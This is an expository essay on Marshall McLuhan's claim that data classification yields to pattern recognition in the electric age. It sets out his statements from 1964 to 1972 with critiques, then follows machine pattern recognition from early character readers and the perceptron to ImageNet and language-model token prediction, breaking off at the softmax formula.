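# Marshall McLuhan's claim that classification yields to pattern recognition in the electric age

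## What McLuhan claimed, and where he said it

Marshall McLuhan (1911–1980) was a Canadian professor of English who became famous in the 1960s for his theories about how media affect the people who use them. In lectures, prefaces, interviews and books from 1964 to 1972, he repeatedly made versions of the claim that once information moves at electric speed, people can no longer manage it by sorting it into categories, and turn instead to recognising patterns in the whole. His best-known wording, "data classification yields to pattern recognition, the key phrase at IBM", comes from the introduction to the second edition of *Understanding Media*.

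McLuhan entered the University of Manitoba intending to become an engineer but switched to literature. He received a doctorate from Cambridge in 1943 with a dissertation on the Elizabethan writer Thomas Nashe, and taught at St. Michael's College in the University of Toronto from 1946 (Eric McLuhan and Zingrone, *Essential McLuhan*, 1995). His first book, *The Mechanical Bride* (1951), dealt with advertising and the press and attracted little notice. In 1961 hardly anyone outside his classes and a small circle of academic admirers had heard of him, according to Playboy, which published a long interview with him in 1969. *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962), on how printing affected Western thought, and *Understanding Media* (1964), which extended the inquiry to television and the computer, made him famous.

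### McLuhan's terms

McLuhan treated every technology as an extension of some human faculty. In *The Medium Is the Massage* (1967), a short picture book he made with the designer Quentin Fiore, he wrote that the wheel extends the foot, the book extends the eye, and electric circuitry extends the central nervous system. He thought each extension shifts the balance among the senses, which changes how people perceive and think. So he expected a new medium to change how people know things as well as how much they know.

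McLuhan called the period that began with the telegraph the *electric age*. He told Playboy that its media were the telegraph, telephone, radio, film, television and the computer, and that the age of print came before it, from roughly 1500 to 1900. Electric media matter to this claim mainly because of their speed. News of an event arrives almost as the event happens, and more arrives before anyone has dealt with it. *Information overload* means that more comes in than a person can handle item by item.

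McLuhan used *data classification* to mean knowing things by separating them and filing them under fixed headings, one after another. His usual example was the school, with its unrelated subjects. He used *pattern recognition* to mean grasping at once how many things hang together, without sorting them first. He never formally defined it, but came closest in a 1964 lecture with the phrase "grasping interrelationships". For example, a pupil who learns about a port's river in geography, its history in history class and its grain trade in economics is classifying knowledge, but recognises a pattern on seeing that the town grew because of the trade, which grew because of the river. McLuhan used the word *configuration* for such a whole, whose parts make sense through their relations to one another. Engineers were already using "pattern recognition" more narrowly, for a machine's assignment of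 an input to a category.

How literally to take McLuhan depends partly on what he meant by *probes*, his term for his own statements. He meant deliberately extreme remarks that might provoke a discovery. He told Playboy that he was "completely ready to junk any statement" that events did not bear out.

### The statements in order

Most of the quotations below come from Kuhns's *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*, which McLuhan's estate publishes online. The 1965 interview comes from a transcript, *Marshall McLuhan 1965* (2016), and the introduction to the second edition of McLuhan's *Understanding Media* (1964) comes from a later reissue.

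| Year | Where | The words that carry the claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Introduction to Harold Innis, *The Bias of Communication* | "the basic difference between classified knowledge and pattern recognition" | Kuhns |
| 1964 | "Cybernetics and Human Culture", lecture | "not the absorption of classified and fragmented data, but pattern recognition" | Kuhns |
| 1965 | Television interview with Frank Kermode | "You cannot cope" in "the old fragmentary classified patterns" | *Marshall McLuhan 1965* |
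| 1966 | *Understanding Media*, introduction to the second edition | classification "yields to pattern recognition" | McLuhan |
| 1967 | "The Invisible Environment", in *Perspecta*, p. 164 | "out of the world of mere data classification" | Kuhns |
| 1967 | *The Medium Is the Massage*, p. 63 | "forced us to move from the habit of data classification" | McLuhan |
| 1969 | *Counterblast*, p. 132 | "no alternative but pattern recognition" | Kuhns |
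| 1971 | "Innovation Is Obsolete", in *Evergreen Review*, p. 47 | speed-up "results in pattern recognition" | Kuhns |
| 1972 | Introduction to Wilson Bryan Key, *Subliminal Seduction* | "Information overload equals pattern recognition" | Kuhns |
| 1972 | *Take Today*, with Barrington Nevitt, p. 64 | "from reaction to anticipation" | Kuhns |

The two texts of 1964 contain the mildest versions of the claim. In one, McLuhan offered the distinction between classification and pattern recognition as a help in reading Harold Innis, a Toronto economic historian who had studied how a civilisation's dominant media bias its knowledge. He called Innis "above all a recognizer of patterns", so pattern recognition here is one scholar's way of working. In the other, a lecture, McLuhan went further and prescribed it for schools, which he thought were still copying the industrial world. He was telling teachers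 what they ought to do, not claiming that electricity had already made everyone think this way.

McLuhan wrote the Innis introduction for the University of Toronto Press edition of 1964, where it begins on page ix. Kuhns lists the sentence about the two kinds of knowledge under 1962, at page 7, but correctly lists a passage from the same introduction under 1964, at page xi.

In *Marshall McLuhan 1965*, McLuhan told the English critic Frank Kermode why classification was giving way to pattern recognition. He said circuitry had brought "an enormous increase in the amount of information that is moving", which the old classified arrangements could not hold. People therefore look for "mythic and structural forms", a need he said poets had foreseen a century earlier. The appeal to myth is easy to overlook because "pattern recognition" now makes most readers think of computers. McLuhan used the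 term for both what engineers did with data and what poets did with legend.

In the second-edition introduction, McLuhan wrote that with the phonetic alphabet, "classified wisdom" replaced the practical wisdom that the Greeks had memorised from their poets, and that "Education by classified data has been the Western program ever since". He claimed that electric speed was now ending that programme. People facing overload, he argued, study configurations, as a sailor does in a story by Edgar Allan Poe, while schools carry on as before and their pupils drop out. This is the fullest of the short statements, and the only one in the table that credits IBM.

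McLuhan's introduction to the second edition of *Understanding Media* is later than the book itself, which came out in 1964, because it answers reviewers of the first edition. Kuhns dates it to 1966. A McGraw-Hill paperback of the book lists a first paperback edition in 1965 and a fifth printing in June 1966, but its copyright page doesn't mention a second edition. This is only weak support for 1966, but no evidence contradicts that date, so this report uses it.

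In "Culture and Technology", also from 1966, McLuhan said that the electric circuit had "restored us to the world of pattern recognition", as Kuhns records. The word "restored" reflects his account, in which pattern recognition is an old ability that the mechanical age had denied to everyone except artists and that electricity gives back.

McLuhan made three more statements of the claim in 1967. In "The Invisible Environment", in a passage that Kuhns reproduces, he applied it to children and called the young person "a data processor on a very large scale". In *The Medium Is the Massage*, he added that people are "forced" to make the shift. He explained that they can no longer build up knowledge "block-by-block, step-by-step", because instant communication makes everything in the environment act on everything else at once. Kuhns places that explanation on page 63, and the sentence containing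 "forced" comes directly before it, so it is almost certainly on the same page.

The third appears in a television film, in which McLuhan said that things now change so fast that "anybody can spot the configuration". NBC broadcast the film on Sunday 19 March 1967, and *NBC Film on McLuhan Reviewed* reprints the New York Times review from the next day. The catalogue entry for *This is Marshall McLuhan* at ACMI, the Australian museum of screen culture, also gives 1967. Kuhns wrongly dates the film to 1960, which would make this the earliest statement, four years before the Innis introduction.

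The sentence in *Counterblast* is the bluntest so far, at eleven words with no supporting argument. Earlier the same year, in March 1969, McLuhan had used the phrase "pattern recognition" twice in the *Playboy* interview, which contains the parts of the claim but never combines them. He first said that his method was to treat facts as "means of insight, of pattern recognition" and not as classified data. He then said that change had become fast enough to make such recognition "possible for society at large". Elsewhere in the interview he complained of schools that run on "fragmented and classified data" and called the time "an age of information overload".

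"Innovation Is Obsolete" extended the claim beyond electricity. McLuhan now said that speeding up *any* kind of operation brings out patterns, and that writing had slowed information down "to the point where pattern recognition became impossible", in the passage that Kuhns quotes. This is much broader than his 1964 claim about schools. Taken literally, it rules out pattern recognition in all of literate culture, which is hard to reconcile with what McLuhan had said about artists and with his praise of Innis, who wrote books.

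McLuhan praised Innis again in his 1972 foreword to *Empire and Communications*. According to Kuhns, he called Innis the first to apply pattern recognition to "a wired planet burdened by information overload". Innis died in 1952, so McLuhan was now dating the practice to before television had reached most homes.

*Take Today*, which McLuhan wrote with the engineer Barrington Nevitt, came out on 19 April 1972, according to Kirkus Reviews' notice (1972). The book is about management, and it gives the claim a practical use. Someone who sees the pattern of change can act before the next item arrives, while someone who handles items one at a time can only react. McLuhan and Nevitt wrote of a "feedforward" of knowledge, the counterpart of feedback, which would let managers "know in advance of action". Kuhns dates that passage to 1970, although it belongs to a chapter of *Take Today*. Elsewhere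 in the book they write that there is "no choice but to anticipate the pattern of change itself", as Kuhns quotes them, and they extend the demand to work in general, where jobs now call for "design through pattern recognition", in a line from Kuhns.

Five years later, McLuhan seemed less confident about anticipation. In organism.earth's *Marshall McLuhan in Conversation with Mike McManus* (1977), he said that "at the speed of light" people have very little time to adjust to new situations. When McManus, a television interviewer, asked whether he was still looking for pattern recognition, McLuhan called it "a sort of detective activity" and said he did a lot of sleuthing. His answer describes his own work and does not repeat the claim about society.

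### How the wording changed

The wording gets stronger through most of these statements. "Yields" means that one habit gives way to another, but it doesn't specify how completely. "Forced" makes the change involuntary. "No alternative" rules out every other response to overload, including the ordinary one of ignoring most of what arrives. "Equals" makes the difficulty and its remedy the same thing, so nobody has to do anything to get from one to the other.

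Yet *Take Today*, from the same year as "equals" by the dating in Kuhns, says that electric speed-up "enables us to shift" from overload to pattern recognition. This is close to "possible" in the Playboy interview but differs from "forced", because people may fail to do what speed only enables. McLuhan seems never to have settled which he meant. The setting explains some of the variation, since a slogan suits a picture book and a management book has to leave its readers something to do. His habit of probing probably explains more. None of these passages reports new evidence, so it would be a mistake to read them as a theory he revised step by step in response to evidence.

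### The credit to IBM

McLuhan attributed the phrase to IBM, the computer company, in three different forms. In the second-edition introduction, he calls it a "key phrase". In "Television in a New Light" (1967), he calls it a "pet phrase" and gives it as a full sentence, "We are in the business of pattern recognition." In a February 1968 dedication, which Kuhns reproduces, he calls it a "slogan" of many years' standing and words it as "Information overload requires pattern recognition."

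These do not look like three reports of the same saying, though a company may have more than one. The 1967 version is doubtful because the words that identify the speakers as IBM's managers are in square brackets, and an editorial note in Kuhns marks the identity of "they" as needing confirmation. The sentence also resembles a story McLuhan had already told in the first chapter of *Understanding Media*, where IBM discovers that its business is processing information, not making office equipment. The 1968 version sounds a good deal like McLuhan himself, who published nearly the same thought in *Counterblast* a year later without mentioning IBM.

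McLuhan did know people at IBM. He told Playboy that an IBM executive had remarked to him that the executive's children "had lived several lifetimes compared to their grandparents" before starting school. He may well have picked up the phrase in conversation, and someone at a computer company had very likely used what was by then an ordinary engineering term. But he named no speaker, advertisement or report for it, and Kuhns supplies no IBM document. In 1965 McLuhan had credited only "the electric engineers". The slogan's attribution to IBM therefore rests on McLuhan's word alone.

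## From writing to electric speed: how the argument works and where it is weak

McLuhan never set out his argument step by step. Most of it fits into two paragraphs of the introduction to the second edition of *Understanding Media*, and other texts supply the missing links. In order, it runs like this:

1. The phonetic alphabet led the Greeks to keep knowledge under general headings instead of in memorised poems, and print later strengthened the habit.
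2. Classifying takes time, and it separates things that belong together.
3. Electric media deliver everything at once, so things change before anyone can file them.
4. People therefore study configurations instead.

McLuhan relied on the classicist Eric Havelock for the Greek part of his argument. Havelock's *Preface to Plato* (1963) contrasts the oral and written cultures of Greece. McLuhan called the verse the Greeks memorised the "tribal encyclopedia" and compared its poets to Ann Landers, an American newspaper advice columnist. Plato based his new education on the Ideas, the general forms that particular things share. His pupils would ask what justice is and which acts fall under it, instead of learning from Homer what Achilles did when Agamemnon insulted him.

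McLuhan's explanation of why an alphabet should do this is thin, more an analogy than a mechanism. In the Innis introduction, which Eric McLuhan and Zingrone reprint, he called the alphabet "a technology of visual fragmentation and specialism" that led the Greeks to classifiable data. He seems to mean that people who cut speech into separate letters go on to cut up everything else.

McLuhan faulted classification for being both slow and fragmentary, and he conflated the two faults when he wrote, "When data move instantly, classification is too fragmentary." Slowness matters more as information speeds up, but fragmentation doesn't depend on speed. A school that teaches geography apart from history separates the subjects just as much however fast information moves. So of the two faults, only slowness can explain why classification should fail in the electric age in particular.

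McLuhan was thinking about speed well before he talked about pattern recognition. *Dating key terms*, a chronology of his vocabulary from McLuhan's New Sciences, quotes a May 1959 letter in which he described information moving instantly from everywhere to everywhere. In this new world, he wrote, "the Intuitive Man takes precedence over the Analytic Man". A 1960 text comes even closer to the later slogan: "As information levels rise, fixed point of view yields to inclusive multi-dimensional awareness." He therefore had the idea before he attached IBM's supposed phrase to it.

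Faster news doesn't by itself make a filing system fail. A telegraph brings a grain price from Chicago in minutes instead of days, and a clerk can enter it in the same column as before. The system fails only if more prices arrive than the clerk can enter, or if traders start dealing in something that has no column. Faster communication may cause either problem, but McLuhan treated speed as if it always caused both.

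The last step also has a gap, because people who can't classify everything might ignore most of it, hand the work to someone else or use broader categories. McLuhan offered a short story as evidence that they study configurations instead.

### The sailor in the whirlpool

In Edgar Allan Poe's *A Descent into the Maelström* (1841), a Norwegian fisherman explains how he survived a whirlpool. He and his two brothers fish beyond a dangerous strait, which they cross only at slack water. One day his watch stops and they miss the slack. A hurricane sweeps the youngest brother overboard and drives the boat into the whirlpool. The boat circles the rim for perhaps an hour, then slides down inside the funnel, where it keeps circling among tree trunks, barrels and broken furniture.

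The sailor has given up hope and grown curious, and he amuses himself by guessing which object will sink next. He picks a fir tree, but the wreck of a Dutch merchant ship goes down first. All his guesses turn out wrong, and this sets him thinking. He remembers that the whirlpool throws debris back onto the coast, most of it splintered but some of it undamaged, and he infers that the undamaged pieces never reached the bottom before the tide turned. He also observes that larger objects generally sink faster, that a sphere sinks faster than anything else of its size, and that a cylinder sinks more slowly. He ties himself to a water cask and jumps. About an hour later the boat plunges to the bottom with his elder brother. The cask has gone little more than halfway down when the whirlpool subsides.

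The story suits McLuhan in one respect. The sailor can't stop the current, but he compares how things move in relation to one another, rather than studying any object alone, and finds a part of the whirlpool's action that he can use. This is very much what McLuhan meant by studying a configuration.

But the sailor finds his escape by classifying. He sorts the debris by size and shape, then risks his life on a rule about one class of objects, cylinders. He also needs time, several failed guesses and his memory of the coast. The only thing he takes in "in an instant" is the boat's position as it nears the whirlpool, and his only response is to shut his eyes in horror.

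The story also does not show that overload makes people look for patterns. The sailor explains that wind and spray "take away all power of action or reflection", and he can think only once the boat has dropped out of the wind. His brother sees the same wreckage, clings to a ring-bolt and dies. Poe's editor, T. O. Mabbott, traces the plot to an 1834 magazine story in which the hero faints and never learns how he survived. Mabbott thinks Poe invented the method of rescue.

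McLuhan first used Poe's sailor as a model for critics. *The New American Vortex* (Chrystall, 2007), a dissertation on McLuhan's career, describes an unpublished manuscript of about 1949 in which McLuhan wrote that American culture must be studied as the sailor studied the maelstrom. This was good advice about how to study a culture, but by 1966 McLuhan had turned it into a statement about what people in general do.

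### Where the contrast came from

McLuhan had drawn the contrast by 1943, in his thesis on Thomas Nashe. Medieval and Renaissance schools taught three arts of language: grammar, dialectic and rhetoric. McLuhan described their history as a long quarrel. The grammarians, who interpreted both texts and nature, looked for connections, while the dialecticians divided and defined to test arguments. He put Nashe on the grammarians' side. Eric McLuhan and Zingrone write that McLuhan examined the biases in logic and science that led to Newton's clockwork universe, and that he stayed loyal to the "Ancients".

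McLuhan preferred connection to division some twenty years before he claimed that electricity was bringing connection back. He therefore brought the contrast to electric media and didn't discover it by studying them, though this doesn't make his claim wrong.

He took a sharper version from Kenneth Sayre of Notre Dame, who was, according to Daily Nous' *Kenneth Sayre (1928-2022)*, one of the first philosophers to work actively in artificial intelligence. The Innis introduction includes a long quotation that McLuhan credits to page 17 of Sayre's *The Modelling of Mind* (1963), a book that Sayre and Crosson intended to bring together philosophers of mind and people who simulate mental behaviour on computers. In the quotation, Sayre says that classification is a process that takes time and that a person can do well or badly, whereas recognition "is not time-consuming". Someone may look for a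 long while before recognizing something, but the recognition itself is instantaneous, and it seems to make no sense to speak of unsuccessful recognition.

McLuhan presented this as a discovery by students of computer programming, but Sayre's point is about what two words mean. According to a review signed P. M., Sayre also analysed ordinary language in his book *Recognition*, trying to clear up a confusion between classification and recognition that he partly blamed for the difficulty of building machines that read handwriting.

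Sayre's distinction gives McLuhan less help than he supposed. Recognition is instantaneous in the way that winning a race is. A runner wins at the moment of crossing the line, but has to run the whole distance first. If someone has to look for an hour before recognising a pattern, recognition offers no advantage when information is moving fast. Recognition also can't fail, but only because people don't call it recognition when they turn out to be wrong. Someone who thinks they see a friend across the street, and then finds it is a stranger, didn't recognise the friend at all. People who look for patterns can make the same mistake, and a false pattern may look just like a real one to them.

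Writers also disagree about whether recognising patterns differs from classifying. In *Pattern recognition* (Evolving Thoughts, 2013), John Wilkins treats the two as one activity, a way of learning about the world that is neither deduction nor induction. Stephen Downes, replying on downes.ca, holds that recognition evokes memories directly, without categories. McLuhan's claim depends on something like Downes's view, because if Wilkins is right, people who recognise patterns are still classifying, and classification has not yielded to pattern recognition.

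### The historical claim

McLuhan's short statements mix three claims: that the dominant way of knowing has changed, that overloaded people look for patterns, and that schools should stop teaching classified subjects. Each needs a different kind of evidence, and any one could be true without the others.

The history of scholarship fits poorly with McLuhan's claim that classification yields to pattern recognition as the dominant way of knowing. Ann Blair's *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700* (2003) shows that scholars complained of too many books long before the telegraph, and responded largely by classifying more. The encyclopedist Vincent of Beauvais lamented "the multitude of books" in 1255, and print made the problem worse. A French royal magistrate of the late fifteenth century typically owned 60 books. Montaigne had about a thousand a century later,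 and Montesquieu more than three thousand in the early eighteenth century. Readers copied passages into notebooks under topical headings and made indexes. One owner of a 1508 edition of Erasmus's *Adages*, evidently annoyed by its jumbled list of 257 headings, wrote out an alphabetical index to the list. Blair's *Too Much to Know* (2011) traces such complaints back to antiquity.

This refutes the slogan that overload "equals" pattern recognition. It is a weaker objection to McLuhan's longer argument, which concerns things that change while people are classifying them. A printed book does not change, so an index to Erasmus remains correct for as long as the edition lasts. This defence is fair, but it narrows McLuhan's claim from overload in general to rapid change.

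Even then, categories don't have to be fixed. In 1689 Vincent Placcius, a professor at Hamburg, described a chest in which he hung slips of paper on hooks labelled by topic. Blair reports that he liked it because he could move slips between categories and see all his material at a glance. He was classifying and surveying the whole at the same time. Classification also continued in the electric age. By April 1964 computer researchers were presenting work on generating classification systems automatically.

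McLuhan's dates are also hard to reconcile. He writes in the second-edition introduction that classification has ruled Western education since Plato. But in a passage of *The Gutenberg Galaxy* that Eric McLuhan and Zingrone include, he says an "easy habit of configuration" lasted for centuries and gave way only in the Renaissance. Both can be true only if medieval people learned in one way and thought in another. McLuhan (1971) added to the confusion by saying literacy had made pattern recognition "impossible".

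Innis is an obvious counterexample to that remark, but McLuhan had a partial answer. Innis worked in the twentieth century, well within McLuhan's electric age, and McLuhan thought Innis shared the outlook of modern poets and painters. Alexis de Tocqueville is a harder case. He published *Democracy in America* before the telegraph was in commercial use in the United States, yet McLuhan wrote in *The Gutenberg Galaxy* that Tocqueville could react to his world "not in sections but as a whole". McLuhan explained this by saying that an oral culture had modified Tocqueville's literacy. But if every literate person who sees patterns must have kept some oral habits, no such person can count against the theory.

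A milder version of the claim is more plausible. In the Innis introduction, McLuhan wrote that the oral culture now reviving existed in a "fecund relation" with a written culture that was still powerful. On that view, the balance between the two ways of knowing shifts but neither disappears, which leaves very little of the claim that classification "yields". This version fits more easily with Blair's suggestion that proficient readers in most periods have read in several ways, depending on the circumstances.

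### The psychological claim

McLuhan offered hardly any evidence about how people behave when overloaded with information. The one experiment he describes in the second-edition introduction is the Hawthorne study, in which researchers at an American factory varied the workers' heat, light and leisure and, as he tells it, saw output improve whatever they did. (He places it at General Electric, but the Hawthorne plant belonged to Western Electric.) He thought the workers did better because they had joined in a process of discovery. But nobody had overloaded these workers with information, so the study can't show how people respond to overload.

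Just before this, McLuhan wrote that as input increases, "so does the need for insight or pattern recognition". That is plausible, but a greater need for pattern recognition doesn't show that people do more of it, since people often fail to do what they need to do.

Everyday experience partly supports him. An experienced driver in heavy traffic follows the movement of the whole road without listing the cars, but a learner may see only confusion. If patterns become visible mainly to people who already know the material, overload won't produce pattern recognition in everyone, and those who do recognize patterns may have learned some of that material one item at a time.

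People can also cope with too much information by selecting from it. McLuhan came close to saying this when he praised Innis. He cited the management writer Peter Drucker's view that 10 per cent of events cause the other 90 per cent, and admired Innis for refusing to let the 90 per cent distract him. Innis had to decide what to ignore before he could see how the rest fitted together. McLuhan's slogans don't mention selection, though it is probably most of what an overloaded person does.

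### The educational claim

McLuhan predicted that more and more pupils who had grown up with television would drop out of schools that taught unrelated subjects. He gave no figures, and he didn't consider other reasons for leaving school, such as needing to earn a wage.

McLuhan's remedy was to let pupils do research, such as making as complete an inventory as possible of the effects of the telephone, the radio or the car on their friends' lives. He added that Edmund Bacon, a town planner in Philadelphia, had found schoolchildren to be valuable researchers. This sounds like a good lesson, but an inventory is a list of separate items, and a class would soon start grouping them to make sense of a long one. To see how a port's river, history and grain trade are connected, a pupil also has to learn something about each.

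The remedy also doesn't follow from the rest of the argument. Even if television trains children to take things in whole, a teacher could conclude either that school should do the same or that it should supply the analytic training television doesn't. McLuhan half admitted the second possibility when he suggested making the television image more visual, so that children could get into "the old visual world of the classroom". He called this a temporary expedient.

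McLuhan had also wanted less analysis in schools for other reasons. Chrystall quotes an early essay, "An Ancient Quarrel in Modern America", in which McLuhan argued that close contact with the scientific spirit, whether through logic and dialectics or through physical science, could wait until graduate study. This is the grammarians' side of the quarrel in his thesis. Such reasons can support connected teaching without any theory of electricity, and the case may be stronger without one because it doesn't depend on what television does to children.

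### McLuhan's answer to his critics

McLuhan's distinction between hot and cool media, one of his best-known ideas, is itself a classification. He called radio, photography and cinema "hot" because they are full of information and leave the user little to do, and the telephone, cartoons and television "cool" because they give less information and demand more participation. Yet in a letter that Eric McLuhan and Zingrone quote, he declared that he was "not in any way interested in classifying cultural forms". When the distinction confused his reviewers, he replied that they had failed to recognise how much human outlook was changing. That reply doesn't explain why he sorted media into two categories if he thought classification was giving way to pattern recognition.

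He gave a better answer when discussing the American critic Dwight Macdonald, who had reviewed *Understanding Media* harshly. In an interview, McLuhan (1967) said that Macdonald was trying to classify him, as literary people do, and that classification is "a form of dismissal". Once a doctor says measles, he explained, the rest is routine. Classification therefore comes at the end of an inquiry. He made his own probes extreme because a mild one wouldn't be efficient. McLuhan (1967) told a seminar of museum professionals much the same: "When you have labelled something, perception flickers out." By 1973 he was blaming whole systems of concepts. McLuhan (1973) wrote that the West's "vast apparatus of classifications" keeps people from encountering the world directly.

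This has some merit. A label can keep people from looking further, and Macdonald's readers may well have stopped reading McLuhan once they had a word for him. But the complaint in the interview, that classification is over too soon, is different from the one in the argument about electric speed, which is that classification takes too long.

The measles example also counts against McLuhan's claim. An experienced doctor may recognise measles at a glance from the rash, but recognising it means placing the case in a category, so recognition and classification are the same act here. The diagnosis doesn't end all inquiry either, because the doctor can use it to work out what to expect next and whom the patient may have infected.

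Calling his statements probes protects McLuhan from the charge of dogmatism. But while a remark he is free to drop can start an investigation, it can't justify reorganising what schools teach unless he says which results would make him drop it.

The defence works for hot and cool media if McLuhan meant the two headings as a tool to try out and discard. But then other people can use categories the same way, as Placcius could by moving a slip of paper to another hook, and McLuhan's objection applies only to those who refuse to revise theirs.

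## Pattern recognition in computing and its relation to classification

McLuhan credited the phrase "pattern recognition" to IBM. The engineers who used it in the 1950s and early 1960s meant the specific task of getting a machine to identify an input as one of several known things, most often a letter or digit. Computers could process figures far faster than clerks could type them in, so typing was the bottleneck for anyone with a large file of printed paper.

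Mary Elizabeth Stevens's survey *Automatic Character Recognition* (National Bureau of Standards, 1961) defines recognition in a way that makes it hard to sustain McLuhan's contrast with classification. Recognition, she wrote, is "a process requiring a decision" about which of several possible patterns the machine has sensed. The machine has to choose one entry from a fixed list. She distinguished this from devices that only change a letter into another form. The optophone, a reading aid for blind people first shown in 1912, turned printed shapes into patterns of sound, and the listener had to learn the code.

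Stevens also quoted a remark by other researchers that a Gothic A and an Arabic A are the same character but entirely different patterns. A character is therefore a class, and recognising a letter means putting a pattern into its class. For someone building a reading machine, recognition and classification were the same task, though Sayre had tried to separate them. Bledsoe and Browning (1959), in *Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine*, described the field's efforts as attempts to "discriminate, categorize, and quantitate patterns".

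The simplest method was template matching, in which the machine compares the input with a stored pattern for each character and picks the best fit. In 1959 Oliver Selfridge, an American computer scientist, proposed a looser scheme called Pandemonium. He imagined demons that each looked for one feature of a letter, such as a crossbar. Each letter also had its own demon, which shouted louder the more of that letter's features were found, and a final demon chose the loudest. The scheme considered all the evidence at once, and its output was still a letter of the alphabet. *Pattern Recognition by Machine* (Selfridge, 1960) introduced the problem to readers of *Scientific American*, with a standfirst that described computers as able to think but not yet to perceive.

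By May 1961 IBM had announced the 1418 Optical Character Reader, which read two of the company's own typefaces, and had promised deliveries for early 1962. IBM's *Miscellaneous Input/Output Instructions*, a manual for two of its computers, lists the 1418 among several optical and magnetic readers.

Philco, another electronics company, built 30 address readers for American post offices. They read the city and state on machine-printed envelopes and passed the envelopes to a sorting machine. Hartley (2026) reports in *Tales from the Vault Postal OCR System* that the machines sorted over 4 billion pieces of mail in one year, more accurately than people typing in the destinations. The post office had more mail than people could easily handle item by item, which is roughly the overload McLuhan described. Its engineers responded by using pattern recognition to classify the mail faster.

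### A nine-cell example

A very small program can show how weighing everything together still ends in a label. It has to tell a vertical bar from a horizontal one on a grid of nine cells, and it gives each cell a weight:

```
 0   +1    0
-1    0   -1
 0   +1    0
```

The program adds up the weights of the filled cells. It outputs "vertical" if the total is above zero and "horizontal" if it is below.

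| Figure | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar in the middle column | +2 | vertical |
| Horizontal bar in the middle row | −2 | horizontal |
| Vertical bar in the middle column, bottom cell missing | +1 | vertical |
| Plus sign | 0 | none |
| Vertical bar in the left column | −1 | horizontal |

The damaged bar in the third row still gets the right label because no single cell determines the result. A strict rule requiring the top, centre and bottom cells to be filled would have rejected it. The program fits McLuhan's description of pattern recognition in that it weighs all the cells together instead of checking them one by one. But it can assign only two labels, both chosen beforehand by a person, and the plus sign gets neither.

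The last row shows a different limit. A vertical bar in the wrong column is classified as horizontal because its only cell with any weight is the middle-left one. Each cell contributes the same amount whether or not its neighbours are filled. The program therefore reads the whole grid but not the relations between its parts, which are what McLuhan meant by a configuration. To detect a configuration, it would need an extra unit that responds only when, for example, the top and bottom cells of a column are both filled.

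### From written rules to learned features

A person could write down those weights after a moment's thought. A machine can also reach them by correcting its mistakes:

1. Start with every weight at zero and show the program the vertical bar. The score is 0, which isn't above zero, so add 1 to the weight of each filled cell.
2. Show it the horizontal bar. The centre cell now has a weight of +1, so the program wrongly answers "vertical". Subtract 1 from the weight of each filled cell.

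The top and bottom cells of the middle column end at +1, the left and right cells of the middle row end at −1, and the centre returns to 0. These are the weights in the grid above. The centre's weight was not set by a programmer but returned to zero during training because both bars fill that cell.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, worked out a much larger system on this general principle. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a "retina" of sensory points with random connections to a layer of association cells. Some connections excite a cell and others inhibit it, and the cell fires if the sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. The association cells drive a set of responses, which compete until one suppresses the others. Learning changes how strongly each association cell drives a response. Rosenblatt calculated that with several thousand such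 cells the system should make hardly any errors in telling squares from circles, including ones it had not been shown. He tested related versions in simulation on an IBM 704 computer.

Rosenblatt described a classifier, and he measured its success by how often it assigned a new stimulus to "its appropriate class". But the perceptron comes closer to McLuhan's idea than a template matcher does, because it doesn't compare a new square with a stored picture of one. The new square activates the pathways that earlier squares strengthened, without a separate lookup step. Rosenblatt also reported that one version could separate stimuli from two dissimilar classes without being told which answers were right.

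Rosenblatt acknowledged that the perceptron could learn to name the colour of an object on the left, but that naming the object left of the square was generally too hard because it required recognising a relation between two things. He thought this would take a system "more advanced in principle". The best-known pattern-recognising machine of the period was therefore weakest at the "grasping interrelationships" that McLuhan had in mind.

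Rosenblatt (1962) later complained that people had misunderstood his purpose, and insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model". Engineers building address readers were not trying to model the brain, so the field was not a single project with one idea of what recognition is.

The perceptron learned how much weight to give its association cells, but the points each cell received input from had already been set at random. In *A Pattern-Recognition Program That Generates, Evaluates, and Adjusts Its Own Operators*, Uhr and Vossler objected that programs with elaborate built-in rules often failed on patterns that looked only trivially different to a human eye. The *Transactions of the Symposium on Photo Interpretation* describes a program of the kind they wanted. It measures an input with a set of tests, compares the results with a list for each type of pattern it has processed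 before, and outputs the name of the type whose list is closest. It then raises or lowers the weight of each test according to whether the test helped, drops tests that keep failing, and generates new ones. The program thus develops its own criteria, but it still classifies each input by choosing from a set of known types.

In *Neural Networks*, Dhaliwal, Lepage-Richer and Suchman (2024) summarise the usual history of neural networks, the family that includes the perceptron. In this account, most researchers abandoned them after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's criticism of 1969, and psychologists and computer scientists revived them in the 1980s. Dhaliwal and colleagues distrust the account because its tellers blame every setback on a shortage of computing power. The training method also changed. With backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely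 known in 1986, an error at the output leads to small corrections in every layer, and the middle layers come to respond to properties of the input that nobody specified. These learned features largely replaced the rules that engineers had written by hand.

### ImageNet's categories

Image classifiers that learned their own features still relied on human categories. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009, took its categories from WordNet, a database in which researchers at Princeton had arranged English words by meaning. Li's team searched the web for pictures for each category and paid online workers to check them. An annual contest that began in 2010 used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won. Its five best guesses missed the right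 label for about 15 per cent of the test pictures, against about 26 per cent for the runner-up.

Krizhevsky's network learned on its own which edges, textures and shapes to rely on, but it could answer only with the contest's categories, which were arbitrary. More than a hundred were breeds of dog and none covered a quarrel or a farewell, so the network could tell one terrier from another but could not report that two people in a picture were saying goodbye. In 2019 ImageNet's makers reviewed the 2,832 categories for people in the full collection and judged more than half of them offensive or too sensitive to use.

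This case fits poorly with the claim that classification yields to pattern recognition. The machine learned to recognise patterns only because people had first sorted an enormous number of pictures, one at a time, under fixed headings, which is very nearly what McLuhan meant by data classification. Later systems relied less on fixed headings. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures paired with captions, and its users could write their own headings after training.

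### The next token as a label

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it has a fixed vocabulary of them. GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 2019, had 50,257. At each step the model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

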